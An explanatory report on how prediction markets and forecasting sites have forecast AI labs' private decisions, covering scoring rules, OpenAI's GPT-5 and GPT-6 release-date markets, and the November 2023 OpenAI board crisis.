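# How well outsiders forecast the private decisions of AI labs

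## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are scored

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their managers and directors decide when to release a new model, whether to hold one back, and who runs the company. A private decision is any such choice that a lab makes, or can still change, before the public hears of it. Insiders are people with confidential knowledge of a lab's plans, such as employees, directors, contractors and major partners. Everyone else is an outsider, including most traders, journalists and regulators.

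Many outsiders forecast these decisions publicly. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Other sites ask people for probabilities directly. Both kinds of forecast are dated, so anyone can later compare them with what the lab did. This comparison is difficult because a forecaster who anticipates none of the events that happen can still get an excellent score.

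### Releases, leadership changes and pauses

Most forecasts about labs concern releases. Labs release new models often and want customers to know, so a question about a release date gets a clear public answer. Leadership changes and board actions are rarer. A few directors can decide on them within days, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

Pauses and withheld models are the hardest decisions to observe. A lab may stop a training run, delay a launch over safety concerns, or keep a finished model to itself, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that the model exists. A question about a pause can therefore resolve as No even though a pause took place.

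An outsider might give a launch date a 40% chance either because the lab has kept its decision secret or because it hasn't decided yet. If the lab has fixed a launch for the 14th and told its partners, a leak, meaning confidential information that reaches outsiders without an official announcement, could move a sensible forecast from 40% to 95% within minutes. But if managers are waiting for test results and will choose a date next week, a well-placed employee may have only a modest advantage over an attentive outsider, and 40% may be about as good a forecast as anyone could make. Real cases often mix the two, since labs move dates they have already set.

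Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a lab has already made a decision. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote that a model it called Astra would be "available soon", without giving a date or version number, according to Stokastic's *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (2026). That wording fits both a scheduled launch and one still under discussion. The difference matters when judging a forecaster's record. If the lab had already decided, a missed forecast means that the information did not get out. Otherwise, it may mean only that the matter was still open.

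### The venues and their numbers

Four venues supply most of the public record. Two of them use real money: Polymarket, which settles its trades on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. On both, a buyer of Yes and a buyer of No together put up one dollar, and the winner takes it. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* uses a private decision as its example, whether a company will launch a new product by the end of the year. Yes costs 70 cents and No costs 30, which the reader takes to mean a 70% chance of a launch.

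The percentage a prediction market displays is not always a price at which anyone can trade. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, so if those are 34 and 40 cents, it shows 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes how Kalshi shows the last traded Yes price as a percentage. In a quiet market the last trade may be older than the latest news, and markets on AI are small. An essay in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus found only dozens of AI markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, with about $25 million in trading, compared with $3.8 billion in markets that track wars, bank failures and similar risks.

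Very low prices need a further correction. Bürgi and colleagues gathered more than 300,000 Kalshi prices, all from the last ten days or so before a market closed, and found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. The events they bet on happened less often than the prices implied, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. If it carries over to questions about labs, a 4-cent contract on a safety pause implies a chance somewhat below 4%.

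Manifold uses a play currency called mana, and every new user gets 1,000 units free. Users trade first against one another's standing offers and then against an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Anyone can open a market on any question, so Manifold can host lab questions that are too obscure for the real-money exchanges.

Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market. Its users enter probabilities, and the site publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Users can also forecast a date by spreading probability over a range of possible days. They don't need to find a trading partner, but they also can't make a trading profit from secret knowledge.

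### Deadlines and wording

Questions about labs usually come as deadline contracts, which pay if an event happens by a given date. Kalshi offered four contracts on when OpenAI would release GPT-6: before September 16, before October 1, before November 1 and before 2027. A set like this is a deadline ladder, and its prices together form a forecast of the date.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of all trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026, uses a case from outside AI to show how to read a ladder of deadlines. On February 21, 2026, one week before the United States struck Iran, the contract for a strike by February 28 traded at 0.20, the one for March 31 at 0.63 and the one for December 31 at 0.75. A strike by February 28 also counts as a strike by December 31, so prices should not fall as the deadline moves later, and the difference between two consecutive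 prices is the probability traders gave to a strike between those deadlines. Traders gave 20% to the last week of February, 43% to March, 12% to the rest of the year and 25% to no strike by the end of December. Someone who saw only the February contract would have concluded that traders thought a strike unlikely, when they thought it likely but expected it later. Someone who sees only one contract on a model release can make the same mistake.

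The resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends in Yes or No, matter as much as the deadline. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Polymarket's rule for GPT-6, which the data site Struct reproduces, counted an open beta test as a release but not a closed one. It required a product named GPT-6 or one that people recognised as the successor to GPT-5, and it excluded anything with a label like GPT-5.5. Under such rules, a forecaster can predict the launch date correctly and still lose money because of the product's name. In early September 2026, Stokastic polled a panel of forecasting models that had not seen the market prices. The median forecast was an 83.5% chance that OpenAI's new model would ship before October 1, but the panel put the chance that it would be called GPT-6 at 39%.

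Platforms differ in who decides the outcome of a question. On Polymarket, a participant proposes the outcome, others may dispute it, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputes. On Manifold, the person who opened the market decides, although moderators can overrule them in exceptional cases. On Metaculus, administrators decide. They can declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if it rested on a false assumption, and in either case it doesn't count towards anyone's score. Questions about pauses are especially at risk of being excluded in this way, because a lab can describe a delay as caution or ordinary testing, or not mention it.

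### The Brier score and the log score

Two formulas do most of the work of scoring. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability of Yes, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

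Suppose a forecaster answers three questions about one lab. She gives a 70% chance that it releases a model by June, and it does. She gives a 20% chance that the chief executive leaves, and he stays. She gives a 10% chance that the lab pauses training, and it does. Her squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, and her Brier score is their average, 0.31. Her error on the pause is the only reason this is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

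The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

The log score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The same three forecasts score ln 0.7 = −0.36, ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.1 = −2.30, for an average of −0.96. Answering 50% every time would have averaged −0.69.

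The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If she had given the pause a 1% chance instead of 10%, her squared error would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, while her log score would have fallen from −2.30 to −4.61. Under the log score, a forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, which Metaculus avoids by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of formula can therefore change which forecasters score best on rare events such as pauses.

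Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a plausible rule without this property, which awards the probability placed on the correct answer. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, but under this rule a forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average and one who says 5% scores 0.80, so exaggerating improves the score. Under the log score, the forecaster who says 17% does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

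Published Brier scores may also use different formulas, so they aren't always directly comparable. One version, for questions with several possible answers, adds up the squared error on every answer. On a Yes/No question, it gives exactly twice the ordinary score, according to scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*.

The log score can also separate a forecast of whether something happens from a forecast of when. Fan and colleagues score a whole ladder by the probability it gave to the period in which the event fell. For the strike on Iran, using only the three contracts above, that probability was 0.20, the product of a 0.75 chance of a strike by the end of the year and a 0.27 chance that a strike would come by February 28 if it came at all. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the score of −2.3 (in base 2, as in their paper) splits into −0.4 for whether and −1.9 for when,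 which means that traders lost most of their points on the date.

### Why accuracy misleads

Forecasting sites often advertise their accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. In March 2025, Polymarket reported 90.4% accuracy for prices one month before resolution. But most questions end in No, so a forecaster can score well by always predicting No. Fan and colleagues put the share of No outcomes at 74% for Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets. Metaculus reported 80% for the Yes/No questions in a second-quarter 2025 tournament and 70% for those on its main feed.

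In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, each on whether a lab will announce a pause within the month, two resolve Yes. One forecaster gives every question a 2% chance of Yes. Another gives 60% to six questions, including the two that resolve Yes, and 2% to the other 94.

| | Always 2% | 60% on six questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 96% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.020 | 0.018 |
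| Log score (closer to zero is better) | −0.098 | −0.066 |
| Pauses rated at least 50% likely | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4 |

The forecaster who warned of nothing has the higher accuracy, and the two Brier scores are nearly equal. That forecaster is also better calibrated, even though the other is more useful for warning. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. The first forecaster said 2% and the events happened 2% of the time, which is perfect calibration. The second said 60% and was right a third of the time.

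Recall shows the difference between the two forecasters. It is the share of events that happened which the forecast had rated at least 50% likely beforehand, and it is zero for one forecaster and 100% for the other. Fan and colleagues found that recall on Polymarket was 56% for unscheduled geopolitical events one day before the first news reports, far below the advertised accuracy. Someone who says 90% to everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without a count of false alarms. It also doesn't improve when a forecaster raises their estimate of the chance of a pause from 2% to 30%, though a regulator might find that change very useful.

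Each of these measures depends on when the forecast is read. The Asterisk essay uses prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before a market settles, because a price from the final hour may reflect only the announcement itself. The essay also warns against ranking venues by their scores, because their questions differ in difficulty and too few overlap to compare the real-money markets with Manifold or Metaculus.

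### What a good record would have to beat

A forecaster's score is meaningful only when compared with the score of someone who has no special knowledge. Metaculus publishes a Baseline score, which for a Yes/No question compares each forecast with a flat 50%. That baseline is easy to beat when three-quarters of questions end in No. If 26% of questions end in Yes, someone who answers 26% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The site's Peer score compares forecasters with one another on the same question, so the best of them gets a positive score even if they all missed the decision.

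A fairer comparison is with a forecast that uses the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. For releases, the forecaster can calculate this from the lab's own history. For leadership changes and pauses, the forecaster has to choose what to count. Chief executives in general, founders of technology companies and heads of AI labs, for example, may leave at quite different rates.

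Simple extrapolation is a harder baseline to beat on release dates. If a lab's last four models came out 80, 110 and 110 days apart, the average gap is 100 days, so 70 days after the latest release the next would be expected in about a month. Where there is no regular pattern to extrapolate, Fan and colleagues use a reference that accepts the market's overall probability but gives every remaining day the same chance. For the strike on Iran, that reference turns 75% by the end of December into about 3% by February 28 and 15% by March 31. Traders gave 20% and 63%. They expected the strike later than it happened, but their forecast was much closer than the reference.

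The last baseline is the lab's own public statements. After OpenAI wrote that Astra would be "available soon", it took no special insight to give a high probability of release in the next few weeks. Outsiders earn credit for the probability they gave before such a hint, or for narrowing down the date and the name it left out.

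## Forecasts of model release dates

Outsiders misjudged the release dates of OpenAI's last two numbered generations, GPT-5 and GPT-6, in opposite directions. Eleven months before GPT-5 came out, traders expected it to arrive about six months earlier than it did. About a year before GPT-6 came out, forecasters expected it to arrive six to nine months later than it did. Both final forecasts were close, but traders did not settle on the right answer for GPT-6 until the day before the launch. Much of the error was about what OpenAI would call the model, since traders had a much better idea of when it would arrive.

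### GPT-5

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) has the longest record of forecasts for GPT-5. It opened on March 15, 2023, and drew 1,229 forecasters. The final median was August 14, 2025, a week after OpenAI announced the model on August 7, and the middle half of the forecast ran from July 30 to September 12. Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) drew 113 forecasters and ended with a median of August 12.

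These final values overstate the forecasters' skill, because reports already pointed to a summer launch. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) is an extreme case. It finished at 99.9%, but it resolved the day after the announcement, so the last forecasts may reflect the news.

The score on H559's question gives a better idea of the whole period, because Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question, which here was nearly two and a half years. The community averaged 7.0 on the site's Baseline scale, where spreading probability evenly over all the possible dates scores about zero. The final forecast alone would have scored far higher, so for much of the period the forecast must have been either far from the right date or very vague.

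In 2023, the Metaculus side question *When will GPT5 be announced?* asked for the date under various conditions. The median was August 25, 2024 in a version linked to a deepfake attempt in the news, and November 17, 2025 in a version linked to a bill in Congress limiting language models. Neither condition had much to do with OpenAI's schedule, so the 15-month gap probably arose mostly because few people kept these forecasts up to date. The medians are therefore weak evidence of the main question's forecast at the time.

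In September 2024, Manifold's play-money market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* put the chance of release at 23% before January 2025, 43% before February and 62% before March. If the probability is spread evenly within each month, the median was about February 10, six months before the actual release. Traders lowered the chance of a release before March to 28% in late November and 15% in mid-December, which reduced the squared error on that contract from 0.38 to 0.08 and then to 0.02.

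The September forecast looks better if the name is ignored, because OpenAI did release a large new model in February 2025 but called it GPT-4.5. Many traders may well have had that model in mind. Manifold's rules allowed for a different name only if OpenAI made clear that the model was the one everyone had expected to be GPT-5.

By April 2025, some forecasts were very accurate. A series of Manifold markets with monthly deadlines, including *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?*, gave GPT-5 a 46% chance of release before August and a 70% chance before September. Interpolating between these probabilities gives a median release date of about August 6, one day before the actual launch, which was still more than three months away.

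Another Manifold market, *When will GPT 5 be released?*, gave a different forecast that month. Traders chose a single release month, and they gave May a 29% chance and August only 10%. These probabilities may date from earlier in April, since traders still gave a release that month a 6% chance. But the two markets also had different traders, and neither was large. Manifold's April forecasts can therefore look excellent or poor, depending on which market is cited.

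People who bet that a model would launch before a certain date lost their whole stake even if it launched only slightly later. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) resolved No, and OpenAI released the model a week after the deadline.

### GPT-6 from a year away

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to its list of releases. A year earlier, few forecasters expected it so soon. The Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) opened on August 22, 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out. The following forecasts are from snapshots of that autumn, including two of the H559 page, which listed this one as a related question.

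| Snapshot | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | How late the median was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | May 6, 2027 | November 11, 2026 to January 29, 2028 | 15 | 8 months |
| October 2025 | March 9, 2027 | September 26, 2026 to December 15, 2027 | 16 | 6 months |
| November 2025 | May 27, 2027 | October 27, 2026 to November 16, 2027 | 17 | 9 months |

In all three snapshots, the launch came before the forecast's 25th percentile. A good forecaster should expect one event in four to come that early, so this alone isn't a serious failure of calibration. With so few people taking part, small changes also had large effects. Between October and November, the median moved by 11 weeks while the number of forecasters rose by one.

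The forecasters did better than a simple extrapolation. Stokastic gives the gaps between OpenAI's numbered generations as 16 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 33 months to GPT-4 and 29 months to GPT-5. The average gap of 26 months would have put GPT-6 in October 2027, but OpenAI released it after 13 months. The Metaculus medians implied a wait of 19 to 22 months, so the forecasters expected OpenAI to speed up, though by less than it did.

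Polymarket traders were closer than Metaculus forecasters. In November 2025, Polymarket's price implied about a 51% chance that GPT-6 would be released by the end of 2026, and the price rose soon afterwards. The Metaculus forecast from that month implied a chance of roughly a third. The Polymarket prices come from captions on its GPT-6 page, which are machine-written and often misdated, so they are only a rough guide.

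### The September deadline

Prices for a contract on GPT-6 arriving by September 30, 2026 can be compared over several months. Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket, recorded one of the prices in August, and other snapshots cover the earlier months. Prices from August 30 onwards are for Kalshi's equivalent contract, "before October 1".

| Date in 2026 | Days before launch | Price | Squared error |
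|---|---|---|---|
| April 18 | 138 | 78¢ | 0.05 |
| April 25 | 131 | 57¢ | 0.18 |
| About June 12 | 83 | about 55¢ | 0.20 |
| Mid-August | about 20 | 43¢ | 0.32 |
| About August 23 | 11 | 36–39¢ | 0.39 |
| August 30 | 4 | 46¢ | 0.29 |
| September 2, 11 a.m. | 1 | 19¢ | 0.66 |
| September 2, 3 p.m. | 1 | 88¢ | 0.01 |

Traders' forecasts were much less accurate in the last three weeks before the launch than in mid-April, more than four months out. In those three weeks the error was usually above 0.25, the score for a forecast of 50%, and it was highest on the morning before the launch.

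The April price may have been right for the wrong reason. Orrery recorded a fall of about 20 cents in the week to April 25, the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Some traders had probably expected that model to be called GPT-6, so when it came out under another name, they had to wait for the next model.

Small trades could also move the price. When Struct recorded the contract in June, only 202 people had traded it, for about $10,000 in total. One buyer spent $102 on Yes at 61 cents, about an hour after other trades at 51 and 52 cents, and the price soon fell back. Depending on which trade is used, the squared error in the table could range from 0.15 to 0.24.

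The summer prices are less certain. Polymarket's captions put the September contract at about 78%, and one dates this price to mid-August. This conflicts with Orrery, which had the contract at 43 cents after a one-day fall of 13.5 cents. Traders were paying 78 cents at about that time for a separate contract on OpenAI's next model, Astra, so the caption may have confused the two. If the price dates from late July, as other captions suggest, traders had an error of only 0.05 five weeks before the launch and then lost confidence in a correct forecast.

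### One model, two names

Traders could bet on the same launch through contracts on either Astra or GPT-6. On August 1, OpenAI disclosed that an internal version of Astra, its "next major model", had solved open problems in mathematics. Polymarket opened the market *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) that afternoon. A release under any name counted, as long as OpenAI or credible reporting confirmed that the model was Astra. The GPT-6 contracts required a model with that name or a clear successor to GPT-5.

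Prices from mid-August, including one from Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?*, show how much the name mattered.

| Deadline | Astra | GPT-6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31 | 13% | 11% | No |
| September 15 | 40% | 21% | Yes |
| September 30 | 78% | 43% | Yes |
| Average squared error | 0.14 | 0.32 | |

Dividing the GPT-6 price by the Astra price gives the implied chance that Astra would be named GPT-6, which was a little over half for both September deadlines. Traders were fairly sure of a release by the end of the month, but their uncertainty about the name more than doubled their average error.

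The Astra traders also forecast the date better. They gave a 27% chance to the first half of September, when the launch came. Spreading their 89% chance of release by the end of October evenly over the remaining days would have given that fortnight about 17%. The GPT-6 traders gave the same fortnight 10%. An even spread of their 84% chance of release by the end of the year would have given it 9%, so their ladder added almost no information about timing.

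On Kalshi, the contract for Astra's release before September 18 then rose from 73 cents on August 31 to 82 cents the next evening and 97 to 98 cents on the afternoon of September 2. The squared error fell from 0.07 to 0.03 and then to nearly zero. Most of the last rise followed a September 1 post in which OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release and promised it "soon". The traders deserve some credit for the 73-cent price, which they reached before that post and despite OpenAI's disclosure on August 18 that it had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after a security incident.

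By September 2, Kalshi traders hardly doubted that Astra would be released before October 1. That afternoon, they priced that outcome at 98 to 99 cents and the release of "GPT-6 or greater" by the same deadline at 87 to 89 cents. Both contracts would pay if the model was called "GPT-6 Astra", but only the first would pay if it was called "Astra" or "GPT-5.7". Together, the prices implied an 89% chance of the GPT-6 name.

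The price swung widely before reaching that figure. According to Stokastic, the GPT-6 contract climbed to 61 cents by 4 a.m. and traded as low as 17 cents by 11 a.m., while the Astra contracts stayed at 93 cents or more. For most of the morning, traders were almost certain of a launch but thought OpenAI would probably call the model something other than GPT-6. Shortly before 12:30 p.m., the GPT-6 price jumped to between 83 and 85 cents. In the hour from noon, 22,795 contracts changed hands. The number of open contracts fell from about 86,000 to 80,000, which suggests that some of the buying came from people abandoning bets on No.

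OpenAI published nothing that day that would explain the reversal, and the only report on the name, from late July, described it as undecided. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra the day after the reversal, so the buyers were right. They may have guessed well, or some of them may have known the name in advance.

Stokastic's panel of forecasting models did much worse on the name. Its six forecasts put the chance of "GPT-6" at between 33% and 44%. The reasons given were that OpenAI had used only "Astra" in five official posts and had given its recent models point numbers such as 5.5 and 5.6. One forecast also included the opposite argument, that OpenAI might use a new number to mark a milestone like its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. The panel's median of 39% had a squared error of 0.37, compared with 0.01 for the market's 89%.

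The panel's 39% estimate was a sensible reading of the public evidence, and events with that probability happen often, so it would be unfair to conclude from this that the panel reasoned badly. Its forecast for GPT-6 before October had also moved in the right direction, from about 10% on August 21 to 32% on September 2. Whoever chose the name at OpenAI had no need to leave public clues, so an outsider could read everything available and still give the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

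### What counts as a release

OpenAI took more than a month to launch GPT-6. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) described the release as limited at first to businesses. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own wording, "a limited set of organizations". The next day, access reached Business customers and subscribers to the Pro plans at $100 or $200 a month, while people on the $20 Plus plan had to wait (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on September 22 and announced "GPT-6 for everyone" on October 7.

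Forecasting sites' rules would give the release different dates. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* required commercial access for "at least some users", and September 3 would have met that test. The market's deadline was earlier, though, and traders correctly gave it only a 9% chance in May. Kalshi excluded closed betas but counted an expensive subscription as public access, which points to September 4. Under a rule that required free access for everyone, the date would have been October 7, and the contract for a release by the end of September would have resolved No.

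On September 2, Polymarket traders gave an 85.5% chance that OpenAI would release Astra by September 3, although the company had not published a date. OpenAI did launch the model by then, but only to selected organisations. On a strict reading, this did not qualify under Polymarket's rules, which required access for the general public and excluded private access. Pro subscribers got access a day after the deadline. A forecaster who knew the exact launch date could still have lost the bet by not knowing who would get the model first.

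Traders had run into the same problem in June with GPT-5.6. One page shows a Polymarket price of 93.5% for *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* OpenAI previewed the model to a limited group on June 26 and released it to the public on July 9. If this contract had the same rule on public access as Polymarket's other release markets, it resolved No and the squared error was 0.87, the largest of any forecast mentioned here. Traders were still right that OpenAI would have the model ready by the end of June.

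Metaculus asked separately when OpenAI would announce GPT-5 and when the public could use it, and both questions resolved at the same hour on August 7, 2025. But labs now often release their strongest models in stages, so questions written for launches like GPT-5's leave more to interpretation.

Question writers try to adapt their rules to the ways labs release models. Manifold's GPT-5 series required access in at least four of nine listed countries and did not count a smaller version of the model. If OpenAI restricted access, most of its existing paying customers had to be able to use the model. Under that clause, a launch like Astra's might not have counted until Plus subscribers had access.

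After the launch, Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* required both a version number of at least 6.1 and the word "Astra" in the model's name. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on September 29, would not count under this rule, however capable it was. A rule this precise prevents disputes over names and makes forecasts easier to score, but it can also make them less useful to someone who mainly wants to know when a more capable model will be available.

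### How much the record can show

There does not seem to be a systematic study of how well outsiders forecast AI releases. Fan and colleagues scored ladders from across Polymarket, and the Asterisk essay looked at AI markets of all kinds. Neither result is a substitute for a track record on launches, where the lab chooses the date, the name and the first customers.

The many prices above cover only a few events. For GPT-6 alone, at least two exchanges listed contracts with several deadlines, and a single launch settled nearly all of them. A trader who expected OpenAI to choose another name would have been wrong on every one. Counting these contracts as separate tests would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

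The record covers four launches. Traders did well on GPT-5.5, which came out on April 23, 2026. A week earlier, they gave it a 64% chance of release by that date. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price reached 93% on the day itself, after a leak. Traders did badly on GPT-5.6, and how well they did on GPT-5 and GPT-6 depends on which week and which market one picks. Even a perfect score on four launches would be modest evidence, since someone tossing a coin would call all four correctly one time in 16.

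All four launches also came from one company, OpenAI, which disclosed Astra a month before releasing it and published several posts about it in the meantime. A lab that says less might be harder to forecast, and one with a regular schedule might be easier. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company first released only to selected organisations, will be a useful comparison. On September 2, Kalshi traders gave it a 13% to 14% chance of meeting their market's release rule before 2027. If it doesn't meet the rule, the forecast cannot be scored until the year ends.

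The choice of questions introduces another bias. Polymarket opened its Astra market only after OpenAI had named the model in public, and Kalshi added a September 16 deadline for GPT-6 on the evening of September 1, hours after OpenAI had promised the model "soon". People write questions about launches they have heard of and set deadlines around the dates they hear. The record therefore leaves out the hardest cases, in which a lab is preparing a model that no outsider knows about.

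With those limits, the evidence supports a rough estimate of the error in forecasts of OpenAI's releases. Forecasts made about a year ahead missed by six to nine months, and the direction of the miss changed from one model generation to the next, so a fixed adjustment would not have corrected it. Three weeks before Astra's launch, the median of the Astra ladder was about September 19, 16 days after the actual launch date. The median of the GPT-6 ladder was in mid-October, about six weeks after the launch, although both ladders turned out to refer to the same model.

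## Forecasts of the OpenAI board crisis and other leadership changes

OpenAI gave no warning before its board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and traders on Manifold did not anticipate it. Traders on Manifold and other markets then spent five days forecasting whether he would return. On Sunday night, the price on Polymarket implied a 10% chance. By Tuesday's close, the price on Kalshi implied 76%, and OpenAI announced his return that night.

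### Five days in November

A Manifold market on Altman's position opened in September 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a blog column on prediction markets, the market's price held steady until the day he was fired and then collapsed. A copy of the chart embedded in the column seemed to show a gradual decline from October, as if traders had expected trouble, but the author attributed this to a display error.

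The board's announcement was apparently the first public sign of trouble. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) quoted the board's explanation that Altman was "not consistently candid" and reported that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, would take over temporarily. A day later, Manifold traders thought Altman was unlikely to return within a year, and Murati was their favourite for the permanent job. They raised their estimate to about 50% as reports spread that the board was discussing his return.

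The Polymarket prices below come from two CoinDesk articles, *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* and *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar*. The other prices after the weekend come from Kalshi's own account of its market. Every price from the weekend onwards is for a bet that Altman would return.

| US time | What the public knew | Price | Squared error |
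|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 16 | Nothing unusual | Manifold steady | |
| Friday, November 17 | The board has fired Altman | Manifold collapses | |
| Weekend | Altman and the board are talking | Manifold about 50% | 0.25 |
| Sunday night | Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, is interim chief executive | Polymarket 10% | 0.81 |
| Monday midday | Microsoft has offered Altman a job, and most of the staff threaten to follow him | Polymarket 18% | 0.67 |
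| Monday afternoon | Little new | Polymarket 48–53% | 0.22–0.27 |
| Monday night | Bloomberg reports intensive talks | Polymarket 55%, Kalshi about 60% | 0.20, 0.16 |
| Tuesday afternoon | No deal announced | Kalshi peaks at 88% | 0.01 |
| Tuesday close | No deal announced | Kalshi 76% | 0.06 |

The largest errors followed Shear's appointment, which traders treated as nearly final. CoinDesk mentions no single report that would explain the price's rise from 18 to 50 cents on Monday, but the staff letter was gathering signatures and the directors were in a weak position. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives at one meeting gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit.

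Evidence from a later lawsuit gives some idea of what an insider could have added. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman over its conversion to a for-profit business. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes text messages that came out at the trial. In an exchange with Altman that ran from Sunday evening into Monday, Murati described the situation as "directionally very bad". Early on Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign", and he replied, "For real this time?"

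Anyone who had seen that last exchange could have bet on Altman's return at 18 cents around midday. But Scott's question suggests that there had already been false alarms, and the two sides took nearly two more days to reach a deal. Even people in the negotiations didn't know how the talks would end, so a forecast near 50% was reasonable.

Kalshi's traders were less sure of Altman's return than Kalshi suggested afterwards, when it wrote that the return had been "a foregone conclusion" for them. A price of 60 cents implied a 40% chance that he would not come back. On Tuesday afternoon, the price fell from 88 to 76 cents in the hours before OpenAI confirmed his return.

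### Why the venues disagreed

Polymarket's 10% and Kalshi's 60% are prices from about a day apart. On Monday evening, when both contracts were trading, the two markets were closer, with Polymarket between 48 and 55 cents and Kalshi near 60.

The remaining gap is more likely due to thin trading or a later deadline on Kalshi than to differences in wording. Polymarket's contract, which Struct reproduces, paid if Altman resumed his role by December 31, 2023. Kalshi's market was about who OpenAI's new chief executive would be. If the board had first given the job to someone else and brought Altman back in December, Polymarket's contract would have paid and Kalshi's might not have. That should have made Polymarket's contract more expensive, but it was cheaper.

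Question wording seems to have mattered more on Manifold. After Shear was appointed, traders there were slow to accept that he had replaced Altman, probably because he was only an interim chief executive and they were betting on a permanent one.

The effect of deadlines is clearest within Polymarket. On Monday night, its traders gave Altman a 55% chance of returning by the end of December and Shear a 68% chance of being chief executive at the end of the week. That left Altman at most a 32% chance of being back by the end of the week, so at least 23 points of his 55% had to come from a later return. Either traders expected a longer struggle than the one that took place, or the price in the much smaller Shear market did not yet reflect the news.

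Little money was behind any of these prices. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* reported just over $275,000 in total bets on the return contract when the news broke. One trader had spent about $30,000 of that on Yes, at an average of 65 cents. The contract attracted only 225 traders in total, and their $367,000 in volume includes purchases at 97 cents or more, which are weak evidence of anyone's ability to forecast the outcome.

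Resolution criteria also determine whether an episode like this counts as a departure. Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI* at the end of 2024 was to resolve Yes even if he left and came back. A trader bought at 11% after the firing, and the price later recovered to 93%. The Polymarket contract in Struct's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* counts an absence of any length, so it would record a departure if the board fired and reinstated Altman again.

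### Why the board acted

Traders also bet on why the board had fired Altman, a question that is harder to turn into a contract. Astral Codex Ten describes a Manifold market on it that drew 1.7 million mana in trading. Anyone could add an answer, and some users added near-duplicates, such as one about dishonesty and another about manipulation. The creator promised to count every true answer as true, which rewarded vague answers. One user entered the board's own phrase about candour, which the market's rules then had to exclude.

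A second market offered answers that did not overlap, and its creator could apparently split the payout between them, for example 90% to one motive and 10% to another. By early December, traders in both markets had settled on roughly the same explanation, that Altman had tried to manipulate the board into removing one of its members, Helen Toner.

Toner's account supports part of this. In an interview that Fortune (2024) reported, she said that Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. But she added that the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". By her account, the attempt to remove her strengthened an existing case for firing him.

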